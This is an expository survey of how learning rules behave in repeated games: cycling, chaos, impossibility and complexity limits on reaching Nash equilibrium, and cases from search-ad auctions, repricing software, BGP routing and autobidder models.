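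Suppose both players start with action 1 and keep their current action in a tie. They play (1, 1) once, (1, 2) twice, (2, 2) four times, (2, 3) seven times, (3, 3) 12 times and (3, 1) 19 times. Then they return to (1, 1) for 29 rounds, and the next three runs last 44, 66 and 98 rounds. Each run is longer than the last because a player switches only when the opponent's new action has overtaken a lead built up over the whole history. The runs eventually lengthen by nearly half each time, so the latest ones always make up a large share of that history. After 282 rounds, Row has played action 2 in 62% of them. After 641 rounds, action 2's share has fallen to 27% and action 3's has risen to 61%.

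*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) points out that Shapley's argument assumes particular opening moves and proposes random ones instead. But *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009) reports that the six-step cycle attracts an open set of starting points, so a random start still has a positive chance of leading into it. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), the equilibrium is unstable, and replicator dynamics also ends up on the cycle.

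Replicator dynamics is a no-regret rule, so the record of play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. But that set contains many distributions, and the record can keep moving within it.

Together, the players earn more on the cycle than in equilibrium. One of them earns 1 in each of the cycle's six cells, so their combined payoff is 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium (1/3 each). *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* describes a three-player game by James Jordan where the payoffs on the cycle can also be much better than in equilibrium. A forecaster who assumed equilibrium in such a market would get both the profits and the behaviour wrong.

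### Sensitivity to starting points

A cycle can be predictable if we know where the players are on it. Cheung and Piliouras asked how long such knowledge lasts. They imagine an observer who knows each player's accumulated payoffs only approximately, so the possible positions fill a small region. They then track how the region's volume changes as multiplicative weights moves every point in it.

In matching pennies, each round multiplies the area of such a region, measured in log-odds, by 1 + 4η²p(1 − p)q(1 − q). Near equilibrium this factor is 1 + η²/4, so with a step size of η = 0.1 the area of uncertainty doubles about every 280 rounds. Cheung and Piliouras prove that the growth is exponential in every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones in which each player has one action that is always best. A small error doubles in a time at most of order 1/η², so a forecast lasts roughly four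 times as long if the step size is halved. Growth persists if the players use different step sizes or different rules from the same family, or if many players interact in a network.

The exponential rate applies only while all the probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. In matching pennies the players drift towards fixed actions, where p(1 − p) is close to zero and the area barely grows. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, so the players tend to leave the region where this rate holds.

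Learning can turn chaotic even when the players' interests don't conflict. The delivery vans in an earlier section always settled because they switched roads one at a time. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove that when large populations with strongly aligned interests all learn at once, their behaviour can be chaotic and leave everybody worse off, even though the population's average behaviour over time still converges.

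### How common is it?

Matching pennies and Shapley's game might be exceptions, so several groups have counted failures in random games. The simplest case is best-response play with two players who take turns. Each action has one best reply, so play must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium or repeat a cycle. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang prove in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) that a large game with n actions per player and independent payoffs has about (ln n)/2 cycles on average, and that the longest cycle has length of order √n. With 1,000 actions per player, the average is between three and four cycles. The counts are about the same in zero-sum games, but games where both players get identical payoffs have no cycles.

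Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, calculated that when two players with m actions each take turns best-responding in a random game, their chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m), or 18% for 100 actions. With more than two players, the outcome depends heavily on the order of moves. If the players move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players or actions grows, but if a random player moves each time, they reach one in almost every large game that has one. A fixed rotation can trap them in a cycle that a random order would eventually let them leave.

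Best-response play, though crude, predicts how other learning rules behave. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated 1,000 two-player games with 20 actions each and ran six learning rules, including fictitious play and replicator dynamics, from 100 starting points in each game. The relative size of a game's best-response cycles accounted for more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. Nearly all complicated, competitive games have such cycles. With 10 actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have none.

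*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies a version of multiplicative weights with forgetting. Experimental economists have found that this rule reasonably approximates how people learn. Each action has a score. Every round, the score loses a fraction α of its value and gains what the action would have earned, and the player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × score). With α = 0, this is ordinary multiplicative weights with step size β.

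Galla and Farmer found that learning in random two-player games with 50 actions per player could lead to fixed points, regular cycles or chaos. The players tended to settle when they forgot quickly and their payoffs were nearly zero-sum, but often didn't when they had long memories and less strongly opposed payoffs. In one chaotic case, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before the action became likely again. Galla and Farmer argue that some of the chaos had so many dimensions that a player couldn't forecast its opponent from any reasonable amount of past data.

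Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to more players. They simulated games with two, three, four and five players, giving each player 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively, because payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players. For each setting, they ran the rule from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. They counted play as settled if every probability varied by less than 1% over 10,000 steps. The range of settings in which players failed to settle widened with each added player.

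In a calculation for games with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, play among n players settles only if α/β is above √(e(n − 1)), with β adjusted for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. It is nearly the same for competitive games with many players, so any fixed rate of forgetting eventually becomes too slow as players are added. Even slight forgetting is enough for play to settle in two-player zero-sum games, but not in those with three or more players.

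Even when forgetting makes play settle, it usually doesn't settle at a Nash equilibrium. At a resting point, each action's score is its payoff divided by the forgetting rate α, so the player still gives some probability to actions that earn less than the best one. Play settles when players forget fast partly because they then respond weakly to payoffs.

These figures describe random payoff tables, and real auctions and markets have far more structure. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat random games as a baseline. They argue that if learning settles in some real market, that market must have special features worth identifying.

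### Games that imitate any smooth system

Random games show which behaviours are common, but not the full range of possible behaviours. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved that replicator dynamics can produce almost any behaviour. For any smooth system of differential equations on a finite-dimensional simplex (the shape formed by the possible mixed strategies), any accuracy and any length of time, there is a two-player payoff table that makes replicator dynamics follow the system to that accuracy for that long.

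The construction has to express an arbitrary system in terms of payoffs, which are only weighted sums of probabilities. It first approximates the system's equations by polynomials, then rewrites them as a population model, in which each population's growth rate is a weighted sum of terms such as y₁y₂. It then treats each term as a population of its own. The growth rate of y₁y₂ is the growth rate of y₁ plus that of y₂, so it is also a weighted sum of these terms. Every growth rate is now a weighted sum of populations, and the weights can serve as payoffs. A known transformation turns the populations into probabilities.

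One example is the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of air currents and whose butterfly-shaped path is a well-known example of chaos. Because the equations are polynomials, players learning in a game with an 11 × 11 payoff table reproduce the path exactly, while their average regret tends to zero.

An analyst who knows that the players have low regret therefore knows almost nothing about what they do from day to day. There is no general method for working out the long-run behaviour of a smooth system from its equations, and the theorem implies that the problem is no easier for replicator dynamics just because it comes from a game. An analyst has to use special features of the game or run the system. If the system is chaotic, running it gives a useful forecast only for a limited time.

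The theorem applies only when both players use the same payoff table and start from the same mixed strategy, which must lie on a particular surface in the strategy space. It shows that some games behave this way, but not that a typical market contains a Lorenz system.

### Rules that anticipate the next round

A common reply is that these failures come from poor algorithms. The outward spiral in matching pennies occurs because each player responds to payoffs that are out of date by the time it has moved, and this problem does have two standard corrections.

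In the extragradient method, players first take a trial step using the ordinary rule and observe the payoffs there. They then return to their starting point and take the real step using those payoffs. The optimistic method skips the trial step and replaces the latest payoff uₜ in the formula with 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁, which assumes that the latest change will repeat.

With the extragradient method, η = 1 and both players again starting at a 60% probability of heads, one round moves Matcher's probability to 0.624 and Mismatcher's to 0.528. The product of the four action probabilities, shown in the last column of the earlier table, rises from 0.0576 to 0.0585, so the players are closer to equilibrium. Near equilibrium, their distance from it shrinks by about 10% per round, whereas the ordinary rule increases it by 11.8%. After 15 rounds, both probabilities of heads are within about three percentage points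 of 1/2.

The same tangent argument explains why. If players could use the payoffs that will hold after the step, the step would be tangent to the orbit on which it ends. A tangent to a convex curve lies outside it, so the step would start outside that orbit and move the players inwards.

This works in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium x* that uses every action. Let y be the list of both players' accumulated payoffs, x the strategies that y leads them to play, and v(x) the payoffs of all actions at x. A convex function H(y) is constant along the continuous-time orbits, and its slope at y is x − x*. The product v(x) · (x − x*) is always zero. The players' actual payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. What each would earn by playing its part of x* also cancels, because an equilibrium that uses every action leaves the opponent indifferent. If the players move from y to y′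 = y + ηv(x′), where x′ is the strategy at y′, convexity gives

H(y) ≥ H(y′) − ηv(x′) · (x′ − x*) = H(y′).

So H can't rise. Real players can't know x′ in advance, but both corrections approximate the payoffs at x′. The ideal step lowers H by an amount of order η², and for small η the approximation error is too small to cancel this decrease.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the strategies themselves converge and not only their averages. They also review earlier results. In 2019, Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in two-player zero-sum games if the equilibrium is unique. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues showed that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least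 a fixed percentage per round, known as a linear rate. In 2026, Francesco Orabona proved convergence, without a rate, for a broader class of two-sided optimization problems.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues extend the linear rate to harmonic games, which can have any number of players and needn't be zero-sum. At every combination of actions in a harmonic game, the suitably weighted gains and losses from every switch a player could make alone add up to zero. Matching pennies is harmonic because, at each combination, one player would gain 1 by switching and the other would lose 1. The theorem holds even when a game has several equilibria, and it specifies which one the players reach from a given start. It requires a small enough step size and a mild condition on the game.

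The rate depends on constants that differ from game to game, so the theorem gives no single number of rounds that is enough for every game of a given size. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also cite work by Yang Cai and colleagues showing that, for optimistic rules in zero-sum games, the guarantee for the latest round can be worse than the guarantee for the best round so far.

All players also have to adopt the correction. A calculation like the ones above shows that if Matcher uses the optimistic rule and Mismatcher keeps the ordinary one, both with η = 1, they still spiral outwards near equilibrium, by 4.7% per round. So a retailer that installs a better bidder can slow the cycling but may not end it.

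In Shapley's game the correction fails even if both players use it. The game isn't harmonic. When Row plays 1 and Column plays 3, for example, each could gain by switching and neither could lose, so no weighting makes the changes cancel. The players move away from the equilibrium even in continuous time, where discrete steps add no error. With η = 0.1, ordinary multiplicative weights moves away at up to 1.71% per round, and a version given the next round's payoffs in advance moves away at up to 1.65%. The correction removes an error of order η², but the game itself pushes the players outwards by an amount of order η.

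PPAD-hardness makes it unlikely that any easily computed rule gets close to equilibrium quickly in every game, but it doesn't rule out slow convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that after seven decades nobody knows of a rule with easily computed steps that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. They conjecture that none exists unless P = PPAD.

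## Limits that bind every learning rule

Several theorems show that no learning rule in certain large classes converges in every game. The theorems differ in their assumptions about what the players know and what counts as convergence. They go further than examples of cycling in particular games, since a better rule might still converge in those games.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

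A learning dynamic is uncoupled if no player's rule uses the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and the optimistic rules are all uncoupled. Competing bidding programs usually have to be uncoupled too, since a retailer doesn't know what a sale is worth to its rivals.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time and depend only on the current strategies. It also requires that players who start near the equilibrium approach it at an exponential rate. It doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

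One version of the proof uses James Jordan's three-player game. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds earns 1, and a player who fails earns 0. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

If player 1 shows heads 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%, a convergent uncoupled rule can't move player 1 back towards 50%. A second game differs only in that player 3 earns 1.083 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails. In that game, player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 shows heads 52% of the time, so the current strategies are the only equilibrium and the rule must leave them unchanged. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule can't use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must stay at 52% in the original game too.

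The same argument applies to the other two players. No player corrects its own deviation, so any correction has to come from the players' reactions to each other. Near the equilibrium, these reactions can rotate or stretch a small region of possible strategies, but to a first approximation they keep its volume constant. A rule that pulled in all nearby points at an exponential rate would shrink the region. So no rule can converge this way in both Jordan's game and every slightly altered version of it.

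Players who knew each other's payoffs could calculate the equilibrium and move towards it. In a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, so the theorem is consistent with optimistic rules converging there. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which either the equilibrium concept or the rule must contain some coordination.

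### A loop of equilibria

Knowing everybody's payoffs isn't always enough. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that some games have no convergent dynamic at all, coupled or uncoupled, under a strict definition of convergence. The definition has these requirements:

- Players who start at a Nash equilibrium stay there.
- A continuous function V gives every combination of strategies a number between 0 and 1, and V strictly falls over time whenever the players aren't at an equilibrium.
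- V has the same value at any two equilibria that belong to the same connected set of equilibria.

The proof uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row: 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. Written with Row's action first, they are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), which in that order form the corners of a closed loop. Between (1, 1) and (1, 3), Row plays 1 while Column mixes actions 1 and 3, which both give Column a payoff of 1. Row can't gain by switching, so every such mix is an equilibrium. The loop's other five sides work the same way, with one player keeping a fixed action while the other mixes two equally good ones.

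If some dynamic met the definition, V would be lowest on the loop, so after enough time the dynamic would move every starting point into a thin tube around the loop. A film stretched across the loop, like soap on a wire ring, fits inside the space of strategies because that space has no holes. The dynamic would carry the whole film into the tube while the film's edge stayed fixed on the loop, since players at an equilibrium don't move. But the tube has a hole in the middle, so a film inside it can't span the loop without tearing, and a continuous dynamic can't tear the film.

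Much depends on the last requirement on V. Suppose the players always head straight for (1, 1), slowing to a stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Every path then ends at an equilibrium. But players who start very close to (2, 2) travel all the way to (1, 1), and V would have to fall along this path even though it has the same value at both ends. The dynamic therefore fails the definition, although it would satisfy a forecaster who wanted to know only whether play settles at some equilibrium.

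The game is also degenerate, which for two players means that some mixed strategy using k actions has more than k best responses. Against Column's action 2, for example, all three of Row's actions earn 0. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes such ties.

Milionis and colleagues also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, and this extension covers a range of games near the original, including nondegenerate ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), reports that the argument works for ε up to about 0.09. However, the extension applies only to learning rules under which players stand still at every ε-approximate equilibrium, even if one of them could still gain by moving, and many reasonable rules would keep adjusting.

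### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

In February 2026, Biggar and colleagues turned from whether convergent dynamics exist to how hard they are to compute. Every nondegenerate game has such dynamics, and the team describes two families of them.

The simpler family picks one Nash equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it from wherever they are. The remaining distance can serve as V. But someone has to know the equilibrium before the players can move.

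No fast program can compute this step from every point unless P = PPAD. If one could, running it once would give a direction, and the equilibrium would lie somewhere on the line in that direction. Along a line, the conditions for an equilibrium in a two-player game become quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which can be solved quickly by sorting the roots. A single step would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium quickly.

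The other family uses all of a game's equilibria, which are always odd in number if the game is nondegenerate. It orders them along some direction, then divides the strategy space with parallel walls through the second equilibrium, the fourth, and so on. Players on a wall move toward the equilibrium on it, while those between walls move toward the equilibrium in their region. Close to a wall, their movement blends into the movement on the wall.

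In the game of two cars at a crossing, one possible wall consists of all the points where the two cars are equally likely to go. On the wall, both probabilities move towards 1/6, their value at the mixed equilibrium. If car A is more likely to go than car B, the probabilities gradually move towards the equilibrium where A goes and B stops.

A program that computes these steps quickly could also tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard problem. We would pick a random point, compute the step there, and check whether the line in that direction contains an equilibrium. It always does if the game has only one, but if the game has several, the blending makes the line miss all of them with probability 1. Such a program would therefore imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever giving a false "yes".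 Complexity theorists consider NP = RP very unlikely.

Another theorem covers every dynamic whose steps and progress measure V can both be computed quickly. Such a dynamic would turn the search for an equilibrium into a series of local improvements, so PPAD would lie inside PLS and therefore equal CLS.

Biggar and colleagues' conjecture does not require a computable V. It states that if a dynamic's steps can be computed in polynomial time, and every path leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. This doesn't follow from PPAD-hardness, because a dynamic with easy steps could still converge slowly. Milionis and colleagues point out that some dynamics with easy steps converge to points that are PSPACE-complete to find, which means that finding them is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

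A black-box proof of the conjecture would show how to compute an equilibrium by querying the dynamic's steps at a few points, without looking at how the dynamic works. To show why this approach is unlikely to succeed, Biggar and colleagues imagine a polynomial-time prover and an adversary who claims to have a convergent dynamic. Whenever the prover names a point, the adversary answers with an exponentially small step in essentially the direction given by the adjustment rule in Nash's proof. The prover could have calculated this step itself, so it learns nothing from the answer.

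At the end, the adversary can still describe a convergent dynamic that fits all the answers. The dynamic matches them inside tiny balls around the points the prover named and jumps to an equilibrium from everywhere else. If P ≠ PPAD, then in some games the prover can't find even an approximate equilibrium from such answers. A proof of the conjecture would probably have to use the internal structure of the program that computes the steps. For now, Biggar and colleagues' main reason for believing the conjecture is that researchers have long failed to find a dynamic that would refute it.

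### How many bits the players must exchange

Other limits don't depend on any conjecture. Suppose each player has unlimited computing power but knows only its own payoffs, so it can learn about the others only from their actions. In a game with 1,000 actions per player, each action conveys about 10 bits, so a two-player game reveals about 20 bits per round. If the players need to exchange B bits to find an equilibrium, every uncoupled rule needs at least B/20 rounds, even if it uses randomness. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) explains that the converse also holds, up to a logarithmic factor.

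Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour used this idea to prove that every uncoupled rule needs at least exponentially many rounds in n to reach an exact equilibrium of some n-player games, as *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) reports. The result is less worrying for mixed equilibria because, according to *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), it relies on a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially long to write down. Approximate equilibria don't have this problem.

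Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that finding approximate equilibria can also require a lot of communication. For some constants ε and c above zero, n players with two actions each must exchange at least 2^(cn) bits to find an ε-approximate equilibrium in the hardest games. This holds even if a small fraction of the players may be arbitrarily far from their best responses. For two players with N actions each, they proved a lower bound of a small fixed power of N. Mika Göös and Rubinstein later raised it to N^(2−o(1)), according to Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

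If two players have N actions each, a payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than send each other their whole tables. With 1,000 actions each, they would need 50,000 rounds to exchange a million bits at 20 bits per round.

The numbers grow much faster with many players. The theorem doesn't give a useful value for c, but suppose c were 0.1. The bound would then be only 32 bits for 50 agents, but about 10¹⁵ bits for 500. Each round reveals one bit per agent, so 500 agents that adjusted once a second would need at least 70,000 years.

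Players have difficulty finding an equilibrium, but checking one requires almost no communication. If someone announces a candidate, each player can check whether its own strategy is a best response and report yes or no. The announcement can also be fairly short. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's sampling argument gives an approximate equilibrium that can be described with 1,659 draws per player, or about 33,000 bits in total.

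Babichenko and Rubinstein create this difficulty by splitting an END-OF-A-LINE instance between two players. For each point, one player has a long table of bits and the other knows which entry shows where the line goes next, so neither can follow the line alone. They then construct a game in which every approximate equilibrium reveals the end of a line.

Weaker goals require much less communication. Two players can find an approximate equilibrium with ε of about 0.382 by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N. If each player has a fixed number of actions, n players can find an exact correlated equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in n.

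### Random search

The theorems about smooth, deterministic rules don't cover rules that use chance. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, describe a simple random rule that reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player repeats its last action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and that action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. At the crossing, the cars behave randomly until the same car goes and the other stops in two consecutive meetings, and then they keep that pattern forever. No fixed uncoupled rule that remembers only the last round reaches a pure equilibrium in all these games.

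The rule amounts to exhaustive search. Ten players with two actions each can play 1,024 combinations. If only one of these is an equilibrium, the players must play it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With 50 players, it takes about 10³⁰ rounds.

To find a mixed equilibrium, the players act randomly until the last K rounds exactly repeat the K rounds before them and each player's action frequencies in those rounds are nearly a best response to the others'. From then on, they use these frequencies as their mixed strategies. For matching pennies with ε = 0.2, Hart and Mas-Colell's general formula gives blocks of 40 rounds, and two random blocks match with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴. Blocks of two rounds would be enough, because each action has an equilibrium probability of one half, but players who don't know each other's payoffs can't know this.

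Dean Foster and Peyton Young's regret testing, published in 2006, works for two players who observe only their own actions and payoffs. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random and plays it for a long period, except in a few randomly chosen rounds when it tries out its individual actions. If one of those actions beat the player's average payoff by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise, it usually keeps the old one.

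Away from equilibrium, at least one player soon finds a better action and draws again. Near equilibrium, this happens only after a misleading run of experiments, so the players spend most of their time there but never settle for good. Hart and Mas-Colell suspect that players who see only their own payoffs can't do much better, because they have to keep experimenting even when they seem to have reached an equilibrium.

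Regret testing can take a very long time to draw strategies close to an equilibrium. Suppose the only equilibrium of a game is for both players to mix evenly over ten actions. The chance that two random mixed strategies both put within one percentage point of the equilibrium probability on every action is roughly 1 in 10²⁰. Regret testing is also uncoupled, so the exponential lower bound applies to versions of it for many players.

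### Copying players who are already in equilibrium

Agents that try to avoid the search by learning from records of players who have already found an equilibrium can still end up far from one. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that this can happen even when the agents copy the recorded behaviour perfectly.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger strategies make cooperation an equilibrium by threatening to defect for ever after any defection. If neither player ever defects, the records contain only cooperation, and the threat never appears in them. A program that always cooperates fits these records perfectly, but an opponent can exploit it by defecting in every round, earning 5 per round instead of 3. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the opponent's total rises from 30 to 50.

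Bergerault and colleagues study this problem in Markov games. If the experts visit every state and the copies match how often the experts take each action in each state, the copies play the same equilibrium as the experts. If the experts never visit some states, copies can match all the recorded behaviour and still let an opponent gain an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Up to a constant factor, this is the largest gain possible.

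Imitation methods that match only how often each state comes up can fail even when the records cover every state. In a three-state game where both players have the same payoffs, the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step, while copies that visit each state as often as the experts do lose 1 per step.

It is also hard to calculate how much a given copying error matters. Even for a fully known two-player game, it is PPAD-hard to compute how close copies with a given error could come to equilibrium at best.

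The guarantees are better if each expert's strategy is dominant, meaning optimal whatever the others do. A copy's error is the sum of the differences between its action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states that the experts visit. If no copy's error exceeds e, no player can gain more than 2ne/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where n is the number of players and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With two players, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.001, this bound is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. If γ is 0.99 instead, the bound is 40 and the largest possible gain is 200.

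For other equilibria, the bound has an extra term for how far a player's best response shifts when the others make small errors. In matching pennies, if Mismatcher shows heads even slightly more than half the time, Matcher's best response changes from an even mix to always showing heads. The extra term is then so large that the bound is useless for patient players, although Matcher gains very little by switching. The strong guarantee therefore applies where agents least need to predict each other, since a player with a dominant strategy can ignore what the others will do.

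## What automated bidders, pricing software and language-model agents have done

Researchers have seen some automated agents settle near an equilibrium and others settle elsewhere, cycle, or never settle. The oldest evidence is of cycling in deployed software.

### Cycles in auctions, shops and networks

In 2002 Overture, which Yahoo bought the following year, auctioned advertising slots beside search results and charged each advertiser the amount it had bid for each click. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) studied a year of bids from 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets.

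In Edelman and Ostrovsky's example, a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until B bids $0.61, which A won't match. A then drops to the minimum bid of $0.05, since it will come second either way. B now needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so it drops too, and the bidding war starts again. Overture offered a program that automatically raised a bid in one-cent steps to reach the highest place the advertiser could afford, and lowered it whenever the advertiser would keep the same place. When two or more advertisers used such programs, their bids tended to form a sawtooth of slow rises and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords at most times.

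Computational hardness can't explain the cycling. A and B have at most 76 sensible bids each, from $0.05 to $0.80, and a computer can easily find a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game that small. Overture's program didn't look for one, and it didn't maximize profit either. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first. By bidding the minimum and coming second, A therefore earns 0.777 × $0.55, or about $0.43, for each click it would get in first place. First place is better for A only at bids up to $0.17, but the program would keep raising A's bid to $0.60. Advertisers who maximized profit would still cycle, because no pair of fixed bids is stable, but A would stop competing for first place at about $0.17.

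Because of the cycling, the advertiser who valued first place most held it only about half the time. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that an auction designed to make truthful bidding optimal would have raised revenue by about 7% on keywords with at least ten bidders, but would have brought in only about two thirds as much as the actual auction on the average keyword. They treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for a click, which probably makes both the values and the revenue estimates too low.

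By 2005 Google and Yahoo had both moved to rules based on second prices. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes for twelve days. On both sites, the median time before a different advertiser took first place was 14 minutes. The researchers couldn't see the bids, so some of the changes may have had technical causes.

Shop prices can cycle in a similar way. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies online sellers who use automatic repricing tools. Sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they adopted a tool, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. The tools' makers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised prices by 11.4%.

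Musolff's best-fitting model treats each seller as choosing a program instead of a price. One program always undercuts, while the other undercuts until the price reaches a floor and then jumps back to a ceiling. If the sellers choose their settings well, neither can gain by changing them, so the sellers are in equilibrium even though prices keep cycling. An analyst who looked only at the prices might wrongly conclude that the sellers had failed to find an equilibrium. However, cycling was relatively rare, even among products Musolff selected because at least one seller used a repricing tool.

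Internet routers can cycle between routes even though no prices are involved. Networks tell each other which destinations they can reach, and each chooses among the available routes by its own rules. *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin, 1996) describes three networks in a ring, where each prefers its neighbour's direct route to its own. No set of choices satisfies all three, so they keep switching routes regardless of the delays between them. A second example has four networks and a stable set of choices, but from some starting points the networks never reach it. Varadhan and colleagues reproduced such oscillations in a laboratory but knew of none on the live internet.

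Customers of the router manufacturer Cisco later reported that routers inside single networks were switching routes endlessly. In *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition*, McPherson, Gill and colleagues (2002) traced one form of this to a conflict between two rules. Routers follow a neighbouring network's stated preference when choosing between routes that leave through it, and otherwise choose the nearer exit. Suppose routes 1 and 3 leave through the same neighbour, which prefers 3, while route 2 leaves through another. Router P has direct access to routes 1 and 2, and is nearer to the exit for 1. Router Q has direct access only to route 3, but is nearer to the exit for 2.

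1. P chooses route 1 and tells Q.
2. Q chooses route 3, which the neighbour prefers to 1, and tells P.
3. For P, route 3 now rules out route 1, but route 2 is nearer than 3. P chooses route 2 and tells Q.
4. Q finds route 2 nearer than 3 and stops offering route 3.
5. With route 3 gone, P returns to route 1.

In an eight-week record from one internet provider's border routers, oscillations of this general type produced about 2.8% of all routing updates. Basu, Ong and colleagues proved in *Route Oscillations in I-BGP with Route Reflection* that deciding whether such a network can settle at all is NP-complete, so operators have no fast general test unless P = NP. The routers keep switching because no stable set of choices exists, not because finding one is slow. Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee a stable set here, since routers don't randomize. The paper's remedy is to make routers announce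 some extra routes, so that no route becomes hidden. Basu and colleagues proved that the modified system always settles, and always on the same routes.

### Autobidders in theory

Modern autobidders follow different rules from Overture's program. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) analyses a mathematical model of them, without data from live auctions. Each bidder has one multiplier, and each bidder's values are scaled so that it meets the advertiser's target if it pays no more than the value it wins. The bidder raises its multiplier at a rate equal to value minus payment, and lowers it when payment exceeds value.

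Two such bidders always converge to an equilibrium, although there may be more than one. With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle forever, so the three shoe retailers in the opening example might never settle. Each advertiser still gets what it asked for on average, so one that checks only long-run averages wouldn't notice the cycle. A bidder's average surplus or shortfall over a period is the change in its multiplier divided by the length of the period. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 10, the average surplus or shortfall over 1,000 units of time is at most 0.01.

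In 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues proved that these markets can also be chaotic by designing one whose bidders approximately imitate Chua's circuit, a standard electronic example of chaos. The main difficulty was that rival bidders push each other's multipliers down, whereas parts of the circuit have to push each other up. The researchers got around this by adding helper bidders, each of which keeps its multiplier close to 3 minus another bidder's. When the original bidder's multiplier rises, the helper's falls, and a third bidder who competes with the helper can then raise its own.

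This market is chaotic even when bidders adjust in small steps. When the steps are large enough, a market with two bidders and two items can be chaotic too. Both analyses assume that every bidder knows its values exactly and that the same items are for sale in every round. Real auctions would add noise, which chaos would amplify.

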